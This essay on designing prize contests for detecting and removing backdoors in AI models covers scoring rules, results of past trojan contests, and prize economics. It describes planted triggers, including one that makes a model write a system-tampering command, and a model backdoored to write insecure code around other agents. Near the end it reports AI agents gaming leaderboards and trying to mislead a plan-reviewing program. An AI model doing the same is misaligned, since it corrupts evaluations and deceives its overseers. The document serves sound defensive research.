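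The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the original benchmark, was then about 75%. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* reports that Konwinski didn't know whether the gap came from prior exposure to the SWE-bench problems or from the contest's problems being harder. Exposure was a reasonable suspicion, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one.

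The gap between K Prize and SWE-bench scores doesn't measure contamination, because the scores come from different programs working on different problems. The K Prize accepted only open models and ran them on Kaggle's machines, while any company could report a SWE-bench score. Konwinski could have learned more by running the same entries on older problems collected in the same way. If they solved many of the older problems and few of the new ones, prior exposure would be the likely cause. If they did badly on both, the K Prize problems were probably harder than those in SWE-bench.

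Creating cases after the deadline weakens the cryptographic commitment described earlier, since the organizer can't publish fingerprints of models that don't exist yet. Entrants might suspect the organizer of designing the new models to hurt a particular entrant. The organizer can instead commit to the code that will make the models, then take the code's random seed from a lottery draw held after the deadline. Anyone can later check that the code and seed produce the announced triggers and settings.

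### Arranging the tests in the $100,000 contest

The 200 hidden models include 25 trojaned ones made with the withheld method, and the leaderboard must not use any of them. A score that mixes known and withheld methods would let entrants adjust their detectors to the new method without knowing what it was. The organizer can build 100 extra models with the three known methods and use only those for the leaderboard:

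| Set | When the organizer runs entries on it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 leaderboard models, known methods | During the contest, with the Ladder rule | Nothing |
| 200 hidden models, known and withheld methods | Once, after the deadline | The ranking |
| 100 fresh models, known methods, made after the deadline | Once, for the five leading entries | Whether the organizer investigates a possible leak |

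Extracting the answers for the leaderboard models earns an entrant no money. Each team should choose one submission for the final run, because a team allowed ten would have ten chances to get lucky.

The leading entry will probably score lower on the fresh models even if everyone was honest. Suppose 40 detectors all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent errors. The luckiest would score about 90% on 200 models, then about 85% on fresh ones. Before accusing anyone, the organizer should compare the leader's drop with the other finalists' drops and with its standard error. If an entry drops from 90% on 175 known-method models to 80% on 100 fresh ones, the standard error of the drop is 4.6 points, so even a ten-point drop is only moderate evidence of a leak.

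Once the organizer publishes the fourth method, the next round needs a new withheld method. The organizer should keep every container so that old entries can run in later rounds without their authors' help. Running an old detector unchanged on a new method shows whether it already works on trojans its author never saw. Retraining it first, through an interface like TrojAI's, shows whether it can adapt when a defender has labelled examples. The organizer should report the two results separately, because a defender with one suspect model has no labelled examples to retrain on.

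Rerunning old entries also shows whether a new round is easier than the last. TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* quotes the K Prize's organizers as expecting people to adapt to a contest that recurs every few months. If scores rise between rounds, the entrants may have improved or the cases may have become easier. Running the previous winner unchanged on the new cases helps separate these explanations, because any rise in its score can't come from a better detector.

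## Scoring and paying for a method that works again

Later rounds can show which detectors still work on new trojans, but entrants have little reason to build such a detector if all the prize money depends on the first round. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with a flat wage than with a bonus. One of their examples is a teacher who neglects curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

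A prize is entirely performance pay, so a contest organizer can't follow the advice to pay flat wages. They can instead measure more of what they want, or withhold the prize until the winner also supplies things that nobody can score, such as readable code.

### What the organizer can pay for

| What the entrant delivers | How the organizer checks it | What a user gains | How to win without a reusable method |
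|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on each model | Compares it with the answer key | A warning | Learn one organizer's habits |
| A recovered trigger | Compares it with the planted one, or tries it on the model | Evidence they can test themselves | Search by hand, or find another input with the same effect |
| A model with its trojan removed | Measures attack success and ordinary accuracy | A model they may be able to use | Suppress only the trigger that the organizer tests |
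| A program that does one of these jobs on new models | Runs it on models its author never saw | A tool | Fit the organizer's process, if the new models come from it too |

A patient team could produce any of the first three by hand for a small set of models. Only the program is a tool, and the organizer still has to choose what it should do and how to score it.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge paid for verdicts and triggers separately. It also had a subtrack in which entrants predicted the label that a trojan makes an image classifier switch to. According to the challenge's *Prizes*, first place was worth $10,000 for verdicts and $5,000 each for target labels and triggers, although a user learns much more from a trigger than from a verdict.

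### Scoring a verdict

Cross-entropy depends on how much probability a detector gave to the truth. If the detector reports a probability p that a model has a trojan, its loss on that model is

−ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

Suppose two detectors wrongly flag the same clean model, one with a probability of 0.90 and the other with 0.99. Their losses are 2.30 and 4.61. A user who treats anything above 0.5 as suspicious would make the same mistake with either detector, yet the second detector's loss is twice as large. A detector that reported 1.00 would have an infinite loss.

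This is why TrojAI's teams learned to clip their probabilities. A detector that always answers 0.99 or 0.01, and is right about 95 models in 100, has an average loss of 0.24. Limiting its answers to 0.95 and 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.20 without changing which models it flags. Reese and colleagues say that the early detectors often put models on the correct side of 0.5, which helps to explain the programme's switch to ROC-AUC. Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC can give very different pictures of the same detector. On one malware round, the detector built on summary statistics of the weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, well above guessing, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

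A detector that is right 95% of the time should report 0.95, so clipping isn't really cheating. Someone with one suspect model also needs a meaningful probability, because they have nothing to rank it against. But the right scale depends on how common trojans are. If a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a flagged model has a 95% chance of containing a trojan in a contest where half the models have one, but about a 2% chance on a download site where one model in 1,000 does.

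It makes sense to rank entries by ROC-AUC and have each entrant fix a threshold before the final run. The organizer can then publish the share of trojans caught and the share of clean models wrongly flagged at that threshold. Neither share depends on how common trojans are, so users can combine both with their own estimate of the trojan rate.

### The 2023 contest on recovering triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) gave entrants a language model with 1,000 trojans. Each of 100 target strings had ten triggers that made the model produce it. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, then submitted 20 guesses at the triggers for each of the other 80. The final ranking used a second model, for which entrants had six days and five submissions. A parallel subtrack used a smaller model.

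The triggers were ordinary sentences. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a remark about investing part of one's income made the model write a command that tampers with a Linux system.

The score was the average of two measures. For recall, the organizers compared each planted trigger with the closest of the 20 guesses, using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and averaged the results. For the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, they fed the guesses to the model and measured how closely its output matched the target. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results:

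| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| UAT, an existing search method | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, another, with its published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| The winning team's version of GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Random sentences in the style of the known triggers get a recall of about 0.14 to 0.17 because they share a few words with the planted ones by chance, so the winning recall doesn't mean the team found one trigger in six. Straznickas and his co-authors, who won the smaller-model subtrack, say that no entrant identified the planted triggers. Other inputs that produced the targets were easy to find, and most entrants had a REASR close to 100%.

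One measure was near its ceiling and the other was at the level of chance, so small accidents could easily decide the leading places. Straznickas and colleagues measured a REASR of 100% on their own machine but got 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards, because of a rounding difference that depended on how many inputs the model processed at once. Two points of REASR count as much as two points of recall, and recall for random sentences varies by only about three points. One team also adapted to the scoring formula by dropping guesses that were too similar to each other, since recall counted only the closest guess.

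The search method, GCG, helps to explain why nobody found the planted triggers. It repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the swap that makes the target most likely. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers in the smaller of the two final models, it stayed at only about 33% of them and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the target more likely. A search that maximizes the target's probability will therefore tend to leave a planted trigger even if it starts there. In the practice model, GCG stayed at just 5.5% of the triggers, and the team attributes the higher share in the final model to extra training that the organizers had added.

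Entrants had more success recovering triggers from image classifiers the year before. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organizers' overview, reports that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines in both detection and reverse-engineering.

### Whether another working trigger deserves payment

Someone who runs a model on their own computer will care that an innocent-looking input can make it write a dangerous command, whether or not anybody planted that input. Paying for any working trigger also led to some useful engineering. Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG and made it focus on the least likely token of the target, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100 processor.

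But the faster search isn't specific to trojans. The team used the same kind of optimizer in the contest's other track, where the goal was to make Llama-2 misbehave and there were no planted trojans. An input that makes a model output a chosen string is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Entrants also didn't have to discover which commands the model would produce, because the organizers had given them the list.

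Straznickas and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would probably lack that list, the sample triggers and the original model. Their search was much faster when it started from a sample trigger for an unrelated target, and it sometimes succeeded within one to three steps.

In a contest about tampering, another working trigger should earn money only if it reveals something about the trojan. The organizer can check this by running the entrant's search on a sham model. If the search finds inputs that produce the same targets about as quickly on the sham model, it has found a general weakness of language models. Testing the finished string on the sham model is less informative, because a string tuned to one model's weights may fail on another even when neither has a trojan.

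The organizer could pay the full prize for finding the planted trigger or a close variant, and perhaps half for a different trigger if the search passes the sham test. Keeping the targets secret would make either result more valuable. A 2024 NeurIPS contest kept REASR as a core measure. VIPL, the research group behind the winning team, reports a 12.1% lead over second place, so the measure can separate entries when the task is hard enough. But the winning method included jailbreak attacks, which don't need a trojan to work.

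### Scoring a removal

An entrant can remove any trojan by destroying the model, so a score for removal has to count what is left. TrojAI used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

Suppose a program cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81%. It removes 76/95 = 0.8 of the attack success and keeps 81/90 = 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A program that leaves the model unchanged scores 0. An attacker who can try repeatedly may still get through at a 19% success rate, so a score of 0.72 may overstate how safe the model is.

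For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the October 2024 round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and NIST's example code had 0.45. Two other entries left the models with average MMLU scores of 0.25 and 0.23, about what guessing among four options would give, but still had fidelities of 0.30 and 0.22.

The formula is flawed because it gives credit for guessing. The example code left the models with an average MMLU score of 0.59. If they started at about that level, a model so damaged that it guesses every answer would keep 0.25/0.59 of its accuracy and could score 0.42 once its trojan is gone. Subtracting 0.25 from both MMLU scores before dividing would reduce that score to 0.

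Fidelity also doesn't show whether the repaired model handles triggered inputs correctly. A traffic-sign classifier that used to read a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit might now read it as a yield sign. Its attack success rate would fall to zero even though it still misreads the sign. The engineering association IEEE describes a Trojan Removal Competition that also measured accuracy on the poisoned inputs. Its winners reached 98.14% accuracy on those inputs, with an attack success rate of 0.12%. The first prize was $5,000.

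None of these measures covers triggers that the organizer didn't test. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

### Results of the 2026 Anti-BAD Challenge

Anti-BAD, the SaTML contest on removing backdoors from language models, had two tasks on generating text, two on classifying English text and two on classifying text in more than 35 languages. Its *Starter Kit* included three backdoored models for each task. According to its *Call for Participation* (2025), the organizers poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. Entrants submitted the models' answers to test inputs, so the organizers scored those answers, not the repaired models.

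The Anti-BAD Challenge first described its score as utility on clean inputs minus the attack success rate, but the results page of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) gives the geometric mean of utility and mitigation. If mitigation means 1 minus the attack success rate, the two formulas can pick different winners. For example, an entry with a utility of 0.98 and an attack success rate of 0.36 beats one with 0.80 and 0.20 on the first formula, by 0.62 to 0.60, but loses on the second, by 0.79 to 0.80. A prize organizer should settle on one formula before launch, since entrants will tune their defences to whichever one they expect.

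The last three columns of the table average the two tasks of each kind in the test phase. The clean reference is a model that the organizers trained without a backdoor, and the baseline averages the weights of the backdoored models.

| Entry | Development phase | Test phase | Generation | Classification | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (1st) | 93.10 | 90.98 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 85.6 |
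| UNIST (2nd) | 91.54 | 87.07 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| ptrcklv (3rd) | 89.97 | 86.76 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| Clean reference | 90.51 | 87.45 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Baseline | 87.38 | 81.15 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

The winner beat the clean reference, perhaps because its models answered ordinary questions better. They can't have had fewer planted defects, since the reference had none. The baseline also beat the reference on generation, probably because averaging several models tends to improve their answers.

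The winner's large lead over the baseline came entirely from classification, in English and other languages. The baseline was slightly ahead on generation, so somebody who wants to repair a chat model would learn little from the overall ranking. They may not be able to use the baseline either, since it works by averaging several versions of the model with different backdoors.

The test phase used new models, and the top three teams finished in the same order as in the development phase. This is decent evidence that their methods work again on new models from the same organizers, but weaker evidence that they would work on backdoors planted by others.

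### Dividing the prize between two rounds

Suppose the organizer of the $100,000 contest pays a share α of the prize on a later round with new insertion methods, and runs each entry there exactly as the entrant first submitted it. A team can either tune its detector to the known methods or build a more general one for an extra $10,000. All the figures here are invented:

| Entry | Chance of winning the first round | Chance of winning the later round | Extra cost |
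|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.40 | 0.05 | $0 |
| General | 0.25 | 0.35 | $10,000 |

The team's expected winnings, after the extra cost, are

tuned: 100,000 × [0.40(1 − α) + 0.05α] = 40,000 − 35,000α

general: 100,000 × [0.25(1 − α) + 0.35α] − 10,000 = 15,000 + 10,000α

With the whole prize on the first round, the tuned entry is worth $40,000 and the general one $15,000. The general entry becomes the better choice only when 45,000α exceeds 25,000, so α must be above about 56%. Moving 10% or 20% of the prize to a later round would not change the team's decision.

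The answer is sensitive to how different the later round is. If the organizer reuses familiar methods, the tuned entry will do better there, and the required share rises:

| Tuned entry's chance in the later round | Share that must depend on the later round |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 56% |
| 0.10 | more than 63% |
| 0.15 | more than 71% |
| 0.20 | more than 83% |
| 0.25 | no share is enough |

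Entrants may also doubt that the later round will happen. If they value a dollar from it at only 80 cents, the original 56% becomes 64%. The organizer can reduce this doubt by setting a date and placing the money with a third party at launch.

Paying everything on the later round would also make teams wait longer for any money, and luck would matter more if that round had few models. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a noisier measure justifies a weaker incentive. The calculation also assumes the other teams don't react. If most of them switch to general detectors, a tuned entry will face less competition in the first round, and its chance of winning there may rise above 0.40.

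The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had a final round on data that the organizers released after the primary round closed. Its prizes were $3,000, $1,000 and $500, together 9% of the $50,000 pool. A team that won both the detection track and the final round would have received $13,000, with $3,000 of that, or 23%, coming from the final round. The real probabilities of winning are unknown, but a share that small would have influenced only teams that had almost decided on a general method.

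### Conditions on payment

Some of the work that makes a detector reusable doesn't improve its score in any round. The organizer can make this work a condition of payment, though each condition will put off some entrants.

| Condition | What it deters | Who may stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reproduces the result | Answers that people worked out by hand | Teams with messy code |
| An open licence | Taking the money and keeping the tool private | Companies that sell detectors |
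| Documentation | Code that only its author can run | Teams short of time |
| An interface for retraining on new models | Settings that fit only one round | Researchers without a software engineer |
| Replication by an outside group | Results that depend on the author's computer or judgement | Teams that can't wait for the money |

Organizers can check code without publishing it. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* required the top three teams to submit their code and a detailed report. The code had to reproduce the results within 24 hours on a single A100, but the organizers promised to keep it private and use it only for verification. This catches cheating but doesn't give users a tool they can install. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge required winners to share their methods, code and models with the organizers. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, told entrants that the organizers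 were verifying the provisional winners' submissions before announcing the winners.

An organizer who wants a public tool should name the licence in the rules at launch. The licence should cover the training code as well as the finished detector, because users need that code to retrain a detector. Attackers will also be able to read the code, which is one more reason to test the leading entries against someone who has studied them.

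TrojAI let teams submit a detector in two ways, both of which ran it on the same hidden models. The first skipped the software checks, so teams could use it for experiments. The second required the retraining interface, and only it produced official results. A prize organizer could do the same, so that teams don't spend weeks on engineering for ideas that turn out not to work.

An organizer can also pay directly for a property that makes a method easier to reuse. The 2022 challenge offered $500 for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks, provided the team shared its code and evidence. The idea is good, but $500 is small compared with a first prize of $10,000.

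Outside replication is the most demanding condition. The organizer could hold back $10,000 of the winner's money and give an independent laboratory only the public code and documentation. The laboratory would install the detector, run it on the contest's models once they are public, and compare the scores with the official ones. It should allow a difference of a few points, because Straznickas and colleagues lost two or three points to rounding alone. The organizer should pay the laboratory a fixed fee whatever it finds, and release the winner's money if the laboratory hasn't reported within, say, 90 days.

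The laboratory should also run the detector on models it has made itself and publish the score. The $10,000 shouldn't depend on that score, because the winner couldn't have known which models the laboratory would choose.

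## Setting the prize and attracting enough capable entrants

Requiring documentation, a retraining interface and outside replication makes a contest more work to enter, so the prize has to be large enough to justify that work. Contest theory, the economics of competing for a prize, gives a rough idea of how much work a given sum can buy.

### What each team will spend

Suppose n identical teams compete for one prize V, and each spends money on independent tries at a solution. If every try is equally likely to turn out best, a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. A team that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect a profit of

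V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², and the team stops when this falls to a dollar. Identical teams spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, derive the same result for what they call trial-and-error projects. For a prize of $100,000 it gives:

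| Teams | Spending per team | Total spending | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

The formula assumes that teams care only about money, don't mind risk, know how many rivals they have, and learn nothing from one try that helps with the next. Real researchers differ in all these ways, so the table is only a guide to how quickly the prize's value to each team falls as more teams enter.

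These sums buy little computing time on a large model. Rando and colleagues gave some teams in their 2024 contest grants of 500 Swiss francs, which paid for about 100 hours on one A100 in Google's cloud, or 5 francs an hour. Jane Street's large models have about 600 gigabytes of weights, so just loading one takes at least eight 80-gigabyte A100s, which would cost 40 francs an hour at that rate. If a franc is worth roughly a dollar, $9,000 rents eight A100s for nine days and $990 rents them for one.

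Neither sum then leaves anything for the entrant's time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, $9,000 pays for 60 hours of work and $990 pays for less than seven.

### Few entrants or many

Economists used to recommend small contests. Taylor (1995) and Che and Gale (2003) both argued for limiting entry to research tournaments, and Che and Gale's ideal number of entrants could be as low as two. Two equal teams each have a rival to beat and an even chance of winning, so both have good reason to work hard.

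Terwiesch and Xu reply that a funder often needs only one excellent entry. More teams bring more approaches, so the best entry can be better even if every team works less. When only the best entry matters, they find that open entry is always right for projects that depend on experiments or on guessing the funder's taste, and right for projects that depend on expertise if expertise varies enough between teams. If the funder cares about the average entry instead, open entry is wrong for all three kinds of project.

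Suppose detectors catch 60% of trojans on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between approaches. The best of 10 detectors would catch about 75%, and the best of 100 about 85%. The larger contest therefore produces a better winner unless having more rivals discourages teams enough to lower each detector's catch rate by more than about 10 points. But if everyone adapts the same published method and the standard deviation is only 2 points, going from 10 teams to 100 raises the winner's catch rate by only about 2 points, and a small loss of effort cancels the gain.

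The best evidence on this comes from programming competitions. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests run by the company TopCoder. In each event, TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, gave every room in a division the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scored the programs automatically. The researchers could therefore compare results on the same problem between rooms with different numbers of rivals. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random.

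Scores fell across the whole room as the number of rivals rose, but the top score held up better than the rest. Extra rivals raised the top score on more uncertain problems and lowered it on less uncertain ones. Boudreau and colleagues judged a problem's uncertainty by how many kinds of knowledge it required, such as graph theory together with text processing.

Trojan detection looks like an uncertain problem, since few people would have predicted that a linear classifier on raw weights could compete with methods that run the model. That uncertainty favours open entry. But TopCoder's entrants competed for 75 minutes in rooms of at most 20, while entrants to a trojan detection prize would spend months on research and pay for hardware. The TopCoder data therefore can't show whether 100 research teams are better than 20.

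The case for small contests may also be weaker than it first appeared. Korpeoglu (2015), in a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, points out that more entrants usually mean a stronger runner-up, so a team has to do better work to win. With this effect included, open entry is more likely to be the best choice than earlier models suggested.

### One prize, several prizes or help with costs

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, identical teams that are indifferent to risk work hardest for a single prize, because adding a dollar to first prize motivates them more than adding it to second. Splitting the money reduces effort only slightly at first. With ten teams and $100,000 in total, each team in the model spends $9,000 when there is a single prize, about $8,700 when there are prizes of $70,000 and $30,000, and about $6,500 when there are five prizes of $20,000.

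Real teams differ in ability, and many can't ignore a 90% chance of earning nothing. If a famous laboratory has already signed up, a weak team has little reason to enter unless there is a second prize. Several prizes also help a funder who wants tools, because the organizer can demand code and an open licence from every team it pays, and the detector that works best on a user's models may not be the one that won. Two or three prizes, with well over half the money going to first place, seem a sensible compromise.

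Costs that a team must meet before its first try are a bigger obstacle. A team's expected profit is V/n², so if getting started costs F, the number of teams that can enter without expecting a loss is at most

√(V/F)

One hundred hours on the eight-processor machine cost about $4,000. At that starting cost, a $100,000 prize supports only five teams. An organizer who releases a very large model may therefore limit entry unintentionally.

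The organizer can use part of the budget to pay these costs. Terwiesch and Xu note that a funder may gain by subsidizing them when open entry is best. Suppose the organizer pays $3,000 of each team's $4,000 and takes the money out of the prize. Eight teams can now enter for a prize of $76,000. Total spending on tries falls from $80,000 to $66,500, but the organizer gets three more approaches. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of eight detectors beats the best of five by 2.6 points on average.

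Paying in stages limits the waste. The organizer could give a small amount of cloud credit to any team with a credible plan, a larger amount once the team's detector beats a published baseline, and the prize at the end. Credit is safer than cash because people have less reason to enter just to collect it. Teams that can't wait a year for their money benefit most. However, the organizer again has to judge plans and take on some of the risk of failure that a pure prize leaves to entrants.

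### What past contests offered and attracted

The table lists planted-defect contests for which at least the prize or the computing requirement is available. Question marks stand for unknown figures.

| Contest | Year | Prize money | Registered teams | Valid entries | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 2022 | $50,000 | ? | ? | Small image classifiers |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 2023 | ? (top three teams paid) | ? | ? | About 8 A100-hours per full set of guesses, with a well-tuned search |
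| SaTML trigger contest (Rando and colleagues) | 2024 | $7,000 | ? | 12 | Five models with 7 billion weights each; grants covered about 100 A100-hours |
| Trojan Removal Competition | ? | $5,000 for first place | ? | ? | ? |
| Anti-BAD Challenge | 2026 | ? | ? | ? | Winners' code had to finish within 24 hours on one A100 |
| Jane Street | 2026 | ? | About 100 entrants | ? | Three models with 671 billion weights each, or free queries |
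| Vulcora | 2026 | Up to $51,200 | ? | ? | Seven copies of a small model |

The 8 hours for 2023 are 1,600 guesses multiplied by the 17 seconds that one winning team's search took. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes how Jane Street reduced entrants' costs by letting them query the models through an online interface. The entrant who wrote it still lost one line of investigation because many requests to the third model never finished.

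Only the SaTML contest has both a known prize and a known number of valid entries, so the table can't show how prize size affects the number of entries. Filling in every cell wouldn't help much, because with seven contests the correlation between prize and entries would have to exceed about 0.75 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and contests with larger prizes also differ in difficulty, publicity and hardware. The Deepfake Detection Challenge offered $1 million and attracted about 2,000 participants, but Facebook's name and Kaggle's audience may also have drawn them.

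The SaTML contest attracted two very good entries with a prize pool of $7,000, so it seems a large prize isn't always necessary.

Counting valid entries also overstates how many are capable. Of the 12 valid entries in the SaTML contest, seven recovered triggers that made the models much less safe. The last two entries had totals within a point of the models' score with no trigger.

Free access doesn't guarantee interest either. Reese and colleagues admit that TrojAI engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped, although people around the world used its public datasets. Outsiders had to package their detectors for NIST's server without pay, while the main teams had contracts that covered this work. This may have kept people away, but they may also have preferred to use the data for their own papers.

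### AI agents as entrants

An entrant can now give much of the work to an AI agent. Chen and colleagues compared agents with human researchers at fixing ten alignment failures, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Ordinary open models already had these failures without anyone planting them, and public benchmarks measured them. The study is therefore evidence about how agents pursue a checkable target, which a prize also provides, but not about how well they find hidden defects.

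For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but never the test questions. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

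For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, and the humans closed 20%.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing a score and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between humans and AI. Two of the three authors work at or with Anthropic, whose model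 they were testing.

The tests on unseen cases are more convincing. Each failure had another benchmark, which the agents never saw, that tested for the same kind of fault in a different setting. The leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. Beating an untrained model is a weak standard, but a method that only fitted the known benchmarks might not have met it. When agents used only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, which is another reason for a contest to vary its cases.

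#### Cheaper attempts

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, or about $6.40 for each of the 150 attempts, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. In the contest formula, a team's budget doesn't depend on the cost of an attempt, so ten teams competing for $100,000 still spend $9,000 each. With $9,000, a team could try seven human ideas at eight hours each or, excluding hardware costs, make about 1,400 agent attempts.

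Cheaper entry also means more entrants. If agents reduce the cost of getting started from $1,000 to $10, the maximum number of teams the prize can support rises from 10 to 100. Limiting each team's submissions then won't be enough to control the organizer's testing costs. Testing one submission on the 200 hidden models takes about 17 processor-hours, which costs $85 at the SaTML price. A thousand submissions would cost $85,000, nearly as much as the prize.

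Terwiesch and Xu calculate that a funder who wants only the best entry should charge no entry fee for trial-and-error projects, but their model leaves out the cost of testing. A refundable deposit would be a reasonable compromise. The organizer could ask for $100 with each official submission and return it if the detector beats a simple published baseline. Serious teams would get their money back, and students could apply for a waiver.

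Agents also find the leaderboard tricks that people find. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The rate was only 2.4%, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an entrant competing for $100,000 might instruct an agent to hide its cheating.

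#### Many attempts, fewer approaches

A thousand AI attempts may contain much less variety than a thousand human ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI researchers' outputs more alike than human researchers' outputs. Chen and colleagues similarly found that 98% of the agents' methods on flattery trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95% of those on power-seeking used the same family of training methods.

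The argument for open entry is weaker when teams' results are correlated. With a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented example, the best of ten independent detectors catches about 75% of trojans. If 100 teams use the same AI model and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the best of their detectors catches only about 71%.

Variety may matter less than this suggests. In Chen and colleagues' study, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. But the failures in that study had well-known published remedies, which an agent could adapt and tune. Nobody has a comparable remedy for trojans in large language models, so an organizer should still want teams that think differently. A small extra prize for the best entry whose method differs from the winner's could encourage this.

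#### False alarms from AI auditors

Direct evidence on agents and planted defects is limited. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a language model trained to write insecure code only when it appears to be working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor examined this model and a clean one ten times each. It reported a hidden behaviour in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of the ten on the clean one. Its yes-or-no answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing.

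The auditor did far better when it had to name the trigger. It identified the multi-agent setting in nine runs on the trojaned model and in none on the clean one. The sample of outputs it received helped, because it included both single-agent and multi-agent cases, which an entrant wouldn't necessarily think to compare. The experiment also covers only one trojaned model and one clean one. Even so, an organizer who expects AI entrants should be wary of paying for a verdict alone, since agents can easily produce confident accusations.

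The success rates in AuditBench have a similar limitation. Sheshadri and colleagues told their single-turn auditing agent that the model had a planted quirk and that its job was to find it. A contest that mixed clean models with trojaned ones would be a harder test.

Before announcing the prize, the organizer can spend about $1,000 having agents attempt the contest. If the agents produce a winning detector within two days, the organizer should either make the contest harder or publish the detector and save the $100,000 prize.

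### When a prize adds work

Paying a team for work it would have done anyway adds nothing except perhaps a deadline. Let c be the cost of entering, b the value to the team of everything other than the cash, such as a publication or a better job, and p its chance of winning. Ignoring risk, the prize changes the team's decision only if

b < c < b + pV

A crowded contest can lose the people who would do the work only if there were a prize. Suppose entering costs $6,000 and a team has a 10% chance of winning $100,000. An academic group that values the resulting paper at $8,000 would do the work without a prize. An engineer from another field who values the recognition at $1,000 would enter only because of the expected $10,000 in winnings. If the contest grows to 100 equal teams, the expected winnings fall to $1,000, so the engineer stays away while the academic group still enters.

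Rewards other than the prize money probably motivated most of the work in the SaTML contest. If its $7,000 had been a single prize, the formula would justify each of 12 teams spending only about $535, or three and a half hours at $150 an hour. The leading entries almost certainly took longer. Rando and colleagues' report on the contest has seven authors, five of whom were prize-winning entrants, so winning also brought a publication. TopCoder's programmers had similar motives. Boudreau and colleagues report that its public ratings serve as status symbols and that employers such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some applicants to obtain one.

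The winning team might never have worked on those triggers without the models, scoring program and deadline that the SaTML contest's organizers supplied. But the contest could have had that effect with a smaller prize or none.

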